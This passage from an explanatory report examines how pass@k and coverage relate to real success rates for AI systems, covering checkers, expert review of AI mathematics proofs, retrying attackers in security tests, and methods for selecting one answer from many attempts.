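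Some open mathematical problems are similar, in that the solution is an object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but easy for a program to check. *About FrontierMath* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a benchmark of such problems. Epoch runs each model four times per problem. A program checks the attempts, and a mathematician must confirm a success before Epoch adds it to its main chart. Because the program rejects most failures, the mathematician's workload depends on how many attempts the program accepts, not how many the model makes.

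Adamczewski and Bloom discuss the limits of these programs. A formula may match a known value to many decimal places without having been proved equal to it. In July 2026 Epoch removed two problems because their programs did not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. Epoch also estimates that 10–40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind. If so, even a perfect system with unlimited attempts would reach only 60–90% coverage.

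Open problems have one advantage for this purpose because nobody has an answer key, so an evaluator can't use one by mistake. A user could in principle use the same checker as the evaluator, and it would take the same resources.

Tests are harder to classify because the answer depends on who has them and when. A company rewriting its payroll program in a new language can run the old and new versions on last year's records and compare the payslips. Pass@k with that comparison as the checker is close to the success rate the company could achieve, except that it also counts programs that match last year's payslips but get next year's wrong.

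Benchmark tests are usually hidden from the model. Brown and colleagues hid the CodeContests tests, but they grouped CodeContests with MiniF2F as tasks that have an automatic checker, where higher coverage means a higher success rate. This is true for a user who has equally good tests. A user who has only the problem description can't run the hidden tests, so the relevant score is one for programs selected without them.

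Stroebl and colleagues used different tests for selecting programs and for grading them. They accepted or rejected programs using the original HumanEval tests, as a user might with their own tests, and then graded the accepted programs on HumanEval+, which adds many more tests. They note that grading with the original tests would have hidden the errors they found. An evaluator can do the same with any benchmark by giving the selector only the tests a user would have and reserving the rest for the final score.

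Most users have no answer key, but some do. A textbook publisher, for example, may have the answers to 500 exercises and want worked solutions. The publisher can use the key to discard every attempt that ends with the wrong number, so coverage is a useful figure, although someone still has to read the working. Coverage is not relevant to a student who has the same exercises but no answers, because the student can't filter the attempts this way.

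### Human experts

Most research mathematics has neither a Lean proof nor an object that a program can check. In *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), which presents its attempts at ten research problems, OpenAI acknowledged that correctness in such work is hard to establish without expert review. Unlike an answer key, experts are available when a system is in use, but they can read only a limited amount.

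Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe what happened when a team tried to grade AI solutions to open problems on a large scale. In December 2025 they ran a Google DeepMind agent called Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website listed as open. Aletheia includes a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and it judged 212 responses potentially correct. Mathematicians marked 12 of these as ambiguous and gave a definite verdict on the other 200:

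| Verdict | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but only for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Nine of the 13 solutions were already in the literature, and in five of those cases Aletheia had itself identified the existing solution. The other four seemed to be new, but Feng and colleagues thought none of them merited a research paper by itself. The problems that GPT-6 Astra solved later in 2026 were much harder, but expert grading is still slow.

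Feng and colleagues describe the stages of the checking but don't report how many hours it took. Most of the team were not specialists in the relevant fields, so they first narrowed the responses to 27, accepting some errors to save the specialists' time. The specialists then examined those closely and asked outside experts when they were unsure whether a correct result was new. Searching the literature and establishing what each problem was supposed to mean took the longest. The count of new solutions fell from nine to four as the team and its readers found earlier work. Experts also sometimes disagreed about whether a solution was correct. Four of the five mathematicians who graded one proof accepted it, and the five still disagreed after discussing it.

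The 6.5% figure is better supported than 13 out of 700. It estimates how often a mathematician who opened an accepted response would have found a solution to the intended problem. The 13 out of 700 is not Aletheia's success rate, because the mathematicians didn't grade the 488 responses that the verifier had rejected, some of which may have been correct, and because some of the 13 only located a published solution.

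*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer idea of how many hours checking takes. Four AI systems were given ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published, and returned 39 solutions. Thirty specialists met for two days to referee them, with two or three assigned to each solution. If all thirty worked both days, each solution took about a day and a half of expert time. The referees often found that a solution treated the routine parts meticulously but passed over the hardest step, so skimming would have been unreliable.

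Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. This figure measures coverage by a pool of four attempts, one from each of four systems, so a mathematician can't use it to predict how any one system will perform.

Machines can now produce proofs much faster than people can referee them at the rate of the First Proof meeting. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts about 372 problems on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Refereeing all 722 manuscripts in the same way as the First Proof solutions would take more than 18 meetings of that size. OpenAI supplied Lean versions of many of the proofs, which makes those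 much easier to referee.

### Adding the cost of review to the score

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, count how many attempts people must read for each valid solution they receive. They consider an AI verifier that discards some attempts and passes the rest to experts. Let p be the share of attempts that are valid. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of valid attempts that the verifier wrongly discards, and the true negative rate, TNR, is the share of invalid ones that it rightly discards. Then

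reviews per valid solution = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR))

The 1 is the valid solution, and the fraction is the number of invalid attempts that experts read for each valid one. If 1% of attempts are valid and there is no verifier, experts read 100 attempts to find each valid one.

Nie and colleagues tested several verifiers on research-level problems, allowing each to discard at most 5% of the valid solutions. The usual method, in which a model judges each solution many times and the outcome is decided by vote, discarded 35.9% of the invalid ones. Their own method, in which a model proposes specific errors in a proof and then checks each one separately, discarded 58.0%. Checking a specific error is easier than judging the whole proof at once. If 1% of attempts were valid and each verifier used its full 5% allowance, experts would read about 68 attempts per valid solution with voting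 and 45 with the new method.

These figures are somewhat favourable to the verifiers, because Nie and colleagues set the cut-off for discarding a solution by using problems whose correct verdicts they already knew. A user with a new kind of problem would first need experts to grade a sample of solutions.

The mathematicians examined 212 responses from Aletheia and found 13 solutions to the intended problems, or one for every 16 responses. Only four of those solutions seemed new, or one for every 53 responses.

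The relevant pass@k also depends on how many attempts someone has time to review. Suppose a system makes 1,000 attempts at a problem, each with a 1% chance of being valid, and an expert has time to read five. Pass@1,000 is almost 100%, but if the expert picks five at random, the chance that at least one is valid is pass@5, or 4.9%. If the better verifier filtered the attempts first, 2.2% of those left would be valid, and the expert's chance would rise to about 11%. An evaluator who reports expert-graded coverage should state how many attempts the experts read as well as how many the system made.

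### Attackers who can retry

Developers and outside evaluators also test whether a system could help someone cause harm, for example by breaking into computers. One common test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the system has to retrieve text hidden on a practice computer. If it retrieves the text, the attempt has worked. A real attacker could likewise often tell whether an attempt had worked by seeing whether they had gained access, and could ignore the failures.

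Pass@k is a fair measure of what an attacker who can check each attempt could achieve in k tries, and pass@1 would understate the danger. McFadyen and colleagues count a run as solved if any submission was right, which fits this attacker's situation better than an ordinary user's. The consequences of error also differ. A buyer may be disappointed if a general benchmark overstates reliability, but a developer may release a system without adequate safeguards if a security test understates what it can do.

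The value of k should reflect how many attempts a realistic attacker could make, and the evaluator should explain the estimate. A k set by the evaluation budget can be misleading. A system that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts has a pass@10 of only about 1%, but an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The argument assumes that failed attempts do the attacker no harm. In reality, defenders may notice one and block any more. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure carries a probability d of ending the attack. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

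p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p at 2% and d at 10%, the attacker has a 17% chance of eventually succeeding, whereas without detection success would be almost certain. If the first failure always ends the attack, the result is pass@1. An exercise on an undefended computer can't measure d, so its pass@k describes an attacker who is never caught. The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but attackers may learn from their failures, and defenders may strengthen the system after seeing them.

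For some kinds of misuse, there is no quick way to check whether an answer works. Someone who asks for a dangerous laboratory procedure and receives 100 different answers can't tell from the text which of them would work. Trying them takes materials, skill and time, and may injure the person or attract attention. An evaluator who grades those 100 answers with a key and reports pass@100 is assuming a checker that the person doesn't have.

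## Choosing one answer without the answer key

A system that has made a hundred attempts at a problem can use several kinds of evidence to choose one without an answer key. It can look for answers that several attempts share, compare the probabilities the model gave to each attempt, have a second model read the attempts, or run them if they are programs. Selection methods differ mainly in which kinds of evidence they use, and each kind can favor a wrong answer.

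### Majority vote

The simplest selector, also called self-consistency, submits the most common final answer across all attempts. It takes almost no compute beyond generating the attempts, but it works only for answers that software can compare, such as numbers or option letters. It doesn't suit proofs, because two correct proofs will almost never match word for word.

Voting works when correct attempts agree and wrong ones give many different answers. It fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one, as 467 was in the divisibility question. More attempts then make voting more likely to select the wrong answer.

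Suppose each attempt gives the correct answer with probability 0.30 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.40. The remaining 0.30 is spread over so many other answers that none gets many votes. After n attempts, the wrong answer leads the correct one by 0.1n votes on average, and chance typically shifts that lead up or down by about 0.83 times the square root of n. After 100 attempts, the average lead is 10 votes and the typical shift is about 8, so the correct answer sometimes wins. After 10,000 attempts, the average lead is 1,000 votes and the typical shift is only about 83, so the correct answer has practically no chance of winning.

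| Attempts | Coverage | Chance that the vote is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 35% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 11% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.01% |

The vote does slightly better with ten attempts than with one because it eliminates the scattered wrong answers. After that, it selects the more common mistake.

The same reasoning applies to any task on which the model has a single most probable answer. That answer's expected lead over each rival grows in proportion to n, while random variation in the lead grows only with the square root of n, so the vote converges to the most probable answer whether or not it is correct. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) prove in *Inference Scaling Laws* that a vote's accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of tasks on which the most probable answer is right, and that its expected accuracy approaches this limit exponentially fast.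 In practice, accuracy can level off early. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) report in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was as accurate with 50 votes as with 10,000 on a set of 15 AIME questions.

### Reasoning models repeat their mistakes

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested whether this makes their wrong answers more alike. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can run with reasoning switched on or off, so Althoubi could compare the two settings while keeping the model the same. Models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters attempted each problem in five benchmarks eight times, and Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would be identical.

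The chance was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, it was 51% with reasoning and 38% without. The result also held on problems where both settings made at least two errors, in all nine comparisons that had enough of them. This check was needed because a model gets fewer problems wrong when it reasons, so the two settings could have differed because their errors came from different problems.

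This should make voting less useful, but reasoning also reduces the number of problems where voting might fail, which are mainly those where fewer than half the attempts are correct. Such problems made up 13.6% of the total on average with reasoning on and 36.9% with it off. The two effects roughly cancelled. Across eight models on MATH-500, voting among eight attempts removed about a quarter of the errors that a single attempt would make, both for reasoning models and for the others. When fewer than half the attempts were correct, the vote still found the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, although that difference could be due to chance. Eight matching answers from a reasoning model may therefore all contain the same mistake, even though the model makes fewer mistakes overall.

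### The model's own probabilities

A selector can also rank attempts by the mean log-probability of their tokens, rather than the total, which would favour short attempts. For Codex, this ranking beat a random pick, but most of the gap between random selection and coverage remained. The method works on programs and other text that can't be put to a vote, but it needs access to the token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

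A model can give a common mistake a high probability, because the probability measures how typical the text is of what the model writes. With reasoning models, a high probability can even be a sign that the answer is wrong. Althoubi fitted a selector that combined six confidence signals, including the probability of the final answer's tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, a high probability counted in an answer's favour with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on. Althoubi suggests that the chain of reasoning has already settled the answer by the time the model writes it down. The probability would therefore reflect how firmly the reasoning had settled the answer, rather than whether the answer was right.

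A system can also keep the vote but give more weight to confident attempts. Althoubi tried seven ways of doing this with eight models on five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. Althoubi used only eight attempts per problem and did not test selectors that discard low-confidence attempts before voting.

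### Reward models

A reward model is a separate model that reads the task and one attempt and returns a score. It is usually trained on examples that people or software have rated. The system can submit the attempt with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. It can instead add up the scores of all attempts that share an answer and submit the answer with the highest total.

The second method is a weighted vote, which Wu and colleagues prove also converges. With enough attempts, it chooses the answer with the largest product of probability and average score. Suppose that in the earlier example the reward model gives the correct answer an average score of 0.8 and the common mistake 0.5. The products are 0.24 and 0.20, so the vote chooses the correct answer. But if the correct answer had a probability of only 0.01, its average score would have to be more than 40 times the mistake's to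 be chosen.

In 2024 Brown and colleagues measured how often these methods chose a correct answer when a large pool of attempts contained one. They applied a plain vote, best-of-N and a weighted vote to their 10,000 attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct at each of 128 MATH problems. The reward model was ArmoRM, which ranked highly at the time on a public test of judging reasoning.

| | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
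|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 82.9% | 98.44% |
| Best selector | 40.50% | 41.41% |

At 10,000 attempts, the pool contained a correct answer to 126 of the 128 problems, but the best selector submitted one for only 53. The extra attempts mostly added correct answers to problems that the model rarely solves. A few correct answers among thousands of wrong ones don't change the result of a vote, and the reward model was not accurate enough to pick them out.

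No selector that reads the working could have closed this whole gap. As the comparison with guessing showed, some correct answers in a pool this large come from luck, and their working would give a good selector no reason to prefer them.

Best-of-N can find a rare correct answer, but it is vulnerable to rare errors in the reward model. Each extra attempt is another chance to produce a wrong answer that the model scores too highly. Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, prove that neither best-of-N nor a weighted vote is guaranteed to improve with more attempts. In a weighted vote, a common answer that deserves half marks can beat a rare one that deserves full marks, even when every score is correct. Their method first removes answers that occur too rarely and then submits the highest-scoring answer that remains. They prove that its performance does not fall as the number of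 attempts grows, and it beat both older methods in their tests on mathematics problems. It still needs enough attempts for the correct answer to pass the frequency cutoff.

Some systems score attempts before they are finished. The model writes several possible next steps, a scoring model ranks the partial solutions, and only the best continue. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared this guided search with independent attempts. They measured coverage, counting a problem as solved if any finished attempt was correct. Guided search did better with one finished attempt. On MATH, with a scorer trained to predict whether a partial solution would lead to a correct answer, independent attempts caught up at about four attempts and were roughly 20 percentage points ahead at 32.

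The guided search fell behind because the scoring model sometimes discarded every partial solution that could have led to the right answer. This accounted for 77% to 89% of the search's failures, depending on the model and benchmark. A bad selector leaves a finished pool of answers unchanged, so a better one can be tried later, but a selector's mistakes during the search reduce the pool's coverage. The loss was larger on difficult problems, and larger still when the training set contained no problems of that difficulty.

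### Model judges and self-verification

A general-purpose language model can act as a judge without special training. The system gives it the task and an attempt and asks whether the attempt is correct. If the judge is the model that made the attempt, this is called self-verification. Zhao and colleagues built a selector this way for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

1. The model makes 200 attempts at a question.
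2. It checks each attempt 50 times. In each check, it rewrites the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, looks for errors and gives a verdict.
3. The software averages the verdicts, and the attempt with the highest average wins.
4. If the leading attempts are within five percentage points of each other and give different answers, the model compares them in pairs. It looks for the place where they diverge and decides which is right there. It repeats each comparison 100 times, and the attempt that wins the most pairings is submitted.

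They ran this once on each of four sets of questions. The last two come from LiveBench, a collection of mathematics problems, logic puzzles and other tasks:

| Questions answered correctly | One attempt | Vote among 200 | Self-verification of 200 | Coverage of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (15) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 | 495 |
| LiveBench mathematics (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 | 164 |
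| LiveBench reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 | 137 |

Self-verification beat the vote on all four sets, though 15 AIME questions are too few to measure the gain. On MATH, the improvement depended on the comparisons in step 4. Without them, self-verification got 457 right, three fewer than the vote.

A judge can find a correct answer that a vote would miss, as one AIME question shows. The question asks how many triples of whole numbers satisfy two equations, and the answer is 601. Only one of the 200 attempts gave 601, while 124 gave 1. The judge's verdicts on the correct attempt averaged 0.98, and no attempt that answered 1 averaged more than 0.36. A weighted vote would almost certainly have failed, because the 124 wrong attempts would have needed an average score of only 0.008 to outweigh the correct one. A frequency cutoff that removed one-off answers would have discarded 601.

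Zhao and colleagues found that the selector's accuracy rose with the number of attempts on questions for which the pool contained a correct answer. This happened even though a larger pool contains more wrong attempts that might fool the selector. Their explanation is that a larger pool is also more likely to include a correct solution that is clearly and completely written, which is easier to verify.

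The system ran 10,000 checks per question, at about 13,000 tokens each, for an estimated $650 per question at the prices of the time. A quick first round to eliminate weak attempts cut this to about $200, and using a smaller model for the checks cut it to $12. In a test with the smaller model as the judge, the system answered 456 of 500 MATH questions correctly, slightly fewer than the vote did, but its AIME score fell only from 8 to 7.

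Judges fail when a wrong solution looks convincing, and different judges tend to be convinced by the same solutions. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A third of them were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of relying on one barely changed the accuracy of the submitted answers on MATH-500, and raised it by at most 4.8 percentage points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

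Weaver, introduced in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), combines the outputs of many imperfect judges and reward models into a single score. When Iyengar submitted the attempt with the highest Weaver score, accuracy on MATH-500 was 86% with 4 attempts per problem and 93% with 64, compared with about 81% when judges made the selection. On GPQA, however, the accuracy of this method was only about 43%, worse than the 46–49% from a single call to one judge. Because a good result in mathematics may not carry over to science, anyone choosing a selector needs to test it on a labelled sample of the kind of task it will face.

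If a judge marks attempts from 1 to 5, many will tie. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) avoids most ties by averaging the possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. An attempt with a 60% probability of a 4 and a 40% probability of a 5 scores 4.4, while one with probabilities of 90% and 10% scores 4.1. Both would otherwise have received a 4. With this method, the paper reports 78.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, and 86.5% on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks for agents.

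Selectors have clearly improved since 2024, but much of the rise in their scores comes from better models making the attempts. On MATH problems, the best selector in Brown and colleagues' experiment submitted a correct answer 41% of the time, and selectors in 2025 reached 93%. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 85% of its MATH questions right on the first attempt, so even picking one of its attempts at random would have done well.

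### Tests that the model writes itself

For programming tasks, a model can write tests from the task description by choosing inputs and working out the expected output for each. The system then runs every program in the pool on these tests and submits one that passes the most. This requires a safe place to run the programs and outputs that software can check.

A model may misunderstand the task in the same way when it writes the programs and the tests. Suppose the task is to sort names alphabetically, ignoring capital letters, and the model overlooks the instruction about capitals. Many programming languages put all capitals before all small letters, so all but one of its programs put "Zoe" before "adam". The tests require the same order, so the correct program fails them.

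*AutoPyVerifier* (2026) reduces this risk by checking its tests against outputs already labelled right or wrong. A language model writes several sets of short Python checks, and a search procedure repeatedly modifies the most promising set so that its verdicts better match the labels. The result counts as deployable selection only if the labels come from earlier tasks, because labels from the evaluation tasks would give the selector access to the answer key.

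### Grouping programs by what they do

Two programs can differ in every line and still do the same thing, so a vote on their text is useless. A vote on their behaviour is possible, and Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, used one to enter programming contests. In these contests, each problem comes with one or two example tests, and a larger hidden set decides whether a submission is correct. AlphaCode, their system, worked in four stages:

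1. It wrote up to a million programs for each problem, half in Python and half in C++. To add variety, the prompts included randomly chosen topic labels and difficulty ratings.
2. It ran every program on the example tests and discarded those that failed. This removed about 99% of them but could still leave tens of thousands. On about a tenth of the problems, no program passed.
3. A second model read the problem and wrote new test inputs. AlphaCode ran the surviving programs on these and grouped together those that gave the same outputs.
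4. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, up to a limit of ten.

The third stage doesn't require anyone to know the correct outputs. An input is useful if it makes programs behave differently, and even an invalid one can do that. Starting with the largest group is a form of majority vote, so it can also fail when many programs share a mistake. Allowing ten submissions makes this problem much less serious. In the example with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.40, the two most common answers in a large pool would almost always include the right one.

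In Li and colleagues' measure, 10@k, the system makes k attempts and chooses ten to submit without seeing the hidden tests. The problem counts as solved if any of the ten passes them. Pass@k is the special case in which the system submits all k. The 10@k score lies between selected accuracy and coverage, because the system has to reduce a million programs to ten by itself, but the hidden tests are then used to find a correct program among those ten. The measure suits a contest in which competitors can make several submissions and learn whether each has passed. For a user who will run only one program, the equivalent score is 1@k.

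The largest version of AlphaCode had these scores on 117 contest problems:

| Attempts per problem | 10@k without grouping | 10@k with grouping |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.9% | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 31.8% | 34.2% |

At the high end, grouping helped about as much as making ten times as many attempts. Both scores remained well below pass@k. When Li and colleagues chose ten programs at random from the whole pool, extra attempts did not improve the score, so the gains from a larger pool depended on the selector.

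Most of the work of selection can sometimes be done by the example tests alone. Li and colleagues list results for the 12-billion-parameter Codex on APPS, another collection of programming problems:

| What Codex submitted | Introductory problems | Interview problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 4.14% | 0.14% | 0.02% |
| One of 1,000, chosen with the example tests | 22.78% | 2.64% | 3.04% |
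| All 1,000 | 25.02% | 3.70% | 3.23% |

On the introductory problems, using the example tests to choose a single submission gave a score within about two percentage points of coverage. These figures are inflated because the hidden tests in APPS are weak. Li and colleagues examined 50 programs by one of their own models that had passed these tests, each for a different problem, and found that 60% were wrong.

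*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) reports that a more recent system, GenCluster, scored at gold-medal level on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. GenCluster used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to write 5,000 programs for each part of a problem, and it also kept to the contest's limit on submissions. Generating more programs raised its score, but it would have scored higher still without the submission limit, so its selector was still missing some correct programs.

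### Writing a new answer

A selector can't score above its pool's coverage, but a system that reads its attempts and then writes a new answer can.

Suppose the pool for the divisibility question contains only two attempts. The first correctly finds 333 multiples of 3, 200 multiples of 5 and 66 multiples of both, but subtracts the 66 only once and gets 467. The second correctly subtracts the overlap twice but miscounts the multiples of 3 as 332, so it gets 400. Both answers are wrong, so coverage is zero. A model that reads both attempts can combine the counts from the first with the method from the second to get the correct answer, 333 + 200 − 132 = 401.

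Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, tested a system that does something similar. A model first judges each attempt against a list of requirements taken from the task and picks a winner. If all the attempts score poorly, or too many judgements are uncertain, it writes up to three new candidates: a repair of the winner, a repair of the runner-up, and a solution with a different approach. The system discards programs that don't compile or that fail the public tests, then chooses between the new candidates and the original winner, with no access to the hidden tests at any stage.

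They ran it on 1,055 programming problems from a benchmark called LiveCodeBench, with five initial attempts at each. For comparison, they applied the selector from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* to the same attempts:

| Model | First attempt | Selected from the five | Coverage of the five | With new candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.22% | 87.58% | 88.91% | 88.91% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.10% | 78.58% | 79.62% | 79.53% |

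All five of Gemma's attempts were wrong on 117 problems, and the system solved 18 of these. All five of Qwen's were wrong on 215, and the system solved 7. But the system also submitted wrong answers to 18 problems for which Gemma's pool contained a correct program, and to 8 for which Qwen's did. Gemma's final score therefore equals its pool's coverage, although the two sets of solved problems differ. Across eight benchmarks and both models, writing new candidates beat selection alone in nine of 16 cases, tied in four and did worse in three.

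A system that reads its initial attempts and then generates new candidates can score higher than the coverage of those initial attempts without any leak from the answer key. To find an upper limit on what its selector could achieve, an evaluator must count the new candidates along with the initial attempts. Generating the new candidates also takes computation, so to test whether reading the earlier attempts helped, the evaluator should compare the system with one that uses the same amount of computation for additional independent attempts.

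## Predicting success when the checker makes mistakes

A user with a pass/fail checker can run it on every attempt and submit one that it accepts. For a single task, the chance of success depends on the number of attempts and three rates: how often the system gets the task right, how often the checker accepts a correct attempt, and how often it accepts a wrong one.

### The success formula

Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, t the chance that the checker accepts a correct attempt, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability

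a = tp

and the checker accepts an attempt, whether right or wrong, with probability

s = a + f(1 − p)

Suppose the system makes N independent attempts and submits one of the accepted ones at random. The chance that the checker accepts at least one is 1 − (1 − s)^N, and any accepted attempt is correct with probability a/s. Multiplying the two gives

selected accuracy = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

Iyengar proves this formula and a longer version for attempts from several models. In this formula, a task fails if the checker accepts nothing. The chance of this happening shrinks to zero as N grows, so selected accuracy approaches a/s, the precision ceiling.

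Suppose 5% of attempts are correct, and the checker accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 45 of the 50 correct ones and 95 of the 950 wrong ones. Only 45 of the 140 accepted attempts are correct, so the ceiling on the success rate is 32%. If the checker instead accepts 1% of wrong attempts, it accepts about 10 of the 950, and the ceiling rises to 83%.

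| Attempts | Coverage | Selected accuracy, f = 10% | Selected accuracy, f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| 100 | 99% | 32% | 82% |
| No limit | 100% | 32% | 83% |

With a few attempts, both checkers give results fairly close to a perfect checker's. At 100 attempts, coverage is 99% in both cases, but with the less accurate checker the user gets a wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

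The ceiling is easier to work out from odds. Wrong attempts outnumber correct ones by 19 to 1 here. A checker that is nine times as likely to accept a correct attempt as a wrong one accepts 9 correct attempts for every 19 wrong ones, so the ceiling is 32%. On a harder task with a success rate of 0.5%, wrong attempts outnumber correct ones by 199 to 1. Even the better checker, which is 90 times as likely to accept a correct attempt as a wrong one, has a ceiling of only 31% on that task. A checker that is good enough for tasks the system often solves can therefore be of little use on tasks that need hundreds of attempts.

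Rejecting correct attempts does less harm if the checker also accepts fewer wrong ones. Halving both t and f leaves the ceiling unchanged, but the system then needs about twice as many attempts to get close to it. Halving t alone lowers the better checker's ceiling from 83% to 70%.

Each accepted attempt is equally likely to be correct, so submitting the first one is as accurate as choosing at random among all the accepted attempts. Making more attempts at that task after the first acceptance therefore wastes money. In a simulation on CodeContests problems, Iyengar found that stopping at the first acceptance cost 5% to 25% less than using the whole budget and had almost the same success rate.

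These results apply to pass/fail verdicts. If the checker gives graded scores and the system submits the highest-scoring attempt, the limit is the share of correct attempts among those with the very highest scores. That share may be higher or lower than a/s.

### A test with deliberately wrong verdicts

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) tests the formula well because its experiment set the checker's error rates exactly. An open model with a billion parameters made 32 attempts at each of 512 GSM8K word problems. Software compared the answers with the key, then reversed a fixed share of its verdicts at random. Reversing 10% gives a checker with t = 90% and f = 10%. The model answered correctly on 20.9% of attempts and had a pass@32 of 77.2%.

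The table compares the measured accuracy with two predictions from the formula. One uses the average success rate, 20.9%, for every question. The other uses rates that vary by question, following a smooth curve (a beta distribution) chosen to match both the 20.9% and the 77.2%.

| Verdicts reversed | Measured | Predicted with one average p | Predicted with varying p |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 99.9% | 77% (fitted) |
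| 10% | 53.1% | 70% | 51% |
| 30% | 28.7% | 38% | 32% |
| 50% | 21.1% | 21% | 21% |

The predictions that use one average success rate are much too high, except in the last row, where the checker is wrong half the time and so does no better than a random pick. They are too high because the ceiling rises steeply with p at first and then flattens, so easy questions raise the average ceiling by less than hard ones lower it. Suppose half the questions have a success rate of 2% and the other half 40%, for an average of 21%. With 10% of verdicts reversed, the ceiling is 16% on the hard questions and 86% on the easy ones, which averages to 51%. If every question had a success rate of 21%, the ceiling would be about 70%.

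Allowing for varying difficulty brings the predictions within about three percentage points of the measurements. With 512 questions, differences of that size could be due to chance. The formula works only if the evaluator applies it to each task, or to a realistic spread of difficulty, and then averages the results.

Majority voting, which needs no checker, scored 45.5% on the same attempts, worse than selection with 10% of the checker's verdicts reversed but much better than selection with 30% reversed.

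Hou also tried a checker that looked only for the required answer tags. It scored 21.3%, about the same as a random pick. On the full GSM8K test set, it accepted every correct answer but also about 93% of the wrong ones, so it gave almost no help in choosing between them. A checker's usefulness depends on how much more often it accepts correct attempts than wrong ones.

The same errors did much less damage when Hou used the checker to train the model. Reinforcement learning with accurate verdicts raised accuracy on the test set from 18.3% to 44.4%. With 10% of verdicts reversed, two training runs reached 42.1% and 45.9%. Training averages over thousands of verdicts, so random errors largely cancel, whereas a selector's result depends on one accepted attempt. The tags-only check also worked poorly in training, raising accuracy to only 26.0% and 22.5%, because its errors were systematic and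 didn't cancel.

### Estimating the error rates

To use the formula, an evaluator needs estimates of t and f from tasks with known answers. Measuring a small f takes many wrong attempts. Even if a checker rejects all of 300 wrong attempts, the usual 95% upper confidence limit on f is still 1%. In the example with p = 5%, raising f from 0 to 1% would lower the ceiling from 100% to 83%.

Like the average p, the average f can be misleading. An average of 1% could mean that the checker accepts 1% of wrong attempts on every task, or that it accepts 10% on a tenth of the tasks and none on the rest. With p = 5% and t = 90%, the ceiling is 83% in the first case and 93% in the second. Real test suites tend to resemble the second case. When Iyengar ran 80,403 CodeContests programs on the example tests that come with each problem, the tests accepted no wrong programs on most problems but accepted a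 large share of the wrong programs on a few.

### When a wrong answer costs something

In the experiment described earlier, Stroebl and colleagues selected programs with the original HumanEval tests and graded them with more thorough ones. The experiment also covered MBPP. They had at least 200 attempts per task from each model on HumanEval and at least 50 on MBPP. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o.

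The weaker a model was on a single attempt, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. This limits how much a weak model can gain from retrying. If GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt is higher than the weak model's accuracy among accepted programs, the weak model can't catch up however many attempts it makes. This was true of several of the models tested. For example, the system with a ceiling of 32% in the first table would always be less accurate than a model that is right 40% of the time on one attempt.

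The limit depends on the tests as well as the model. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in the analysis, and 128 of the 321 from MBPP, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were correct. The same weak models would not have this limit with a proof checker that never accepts a false proof.

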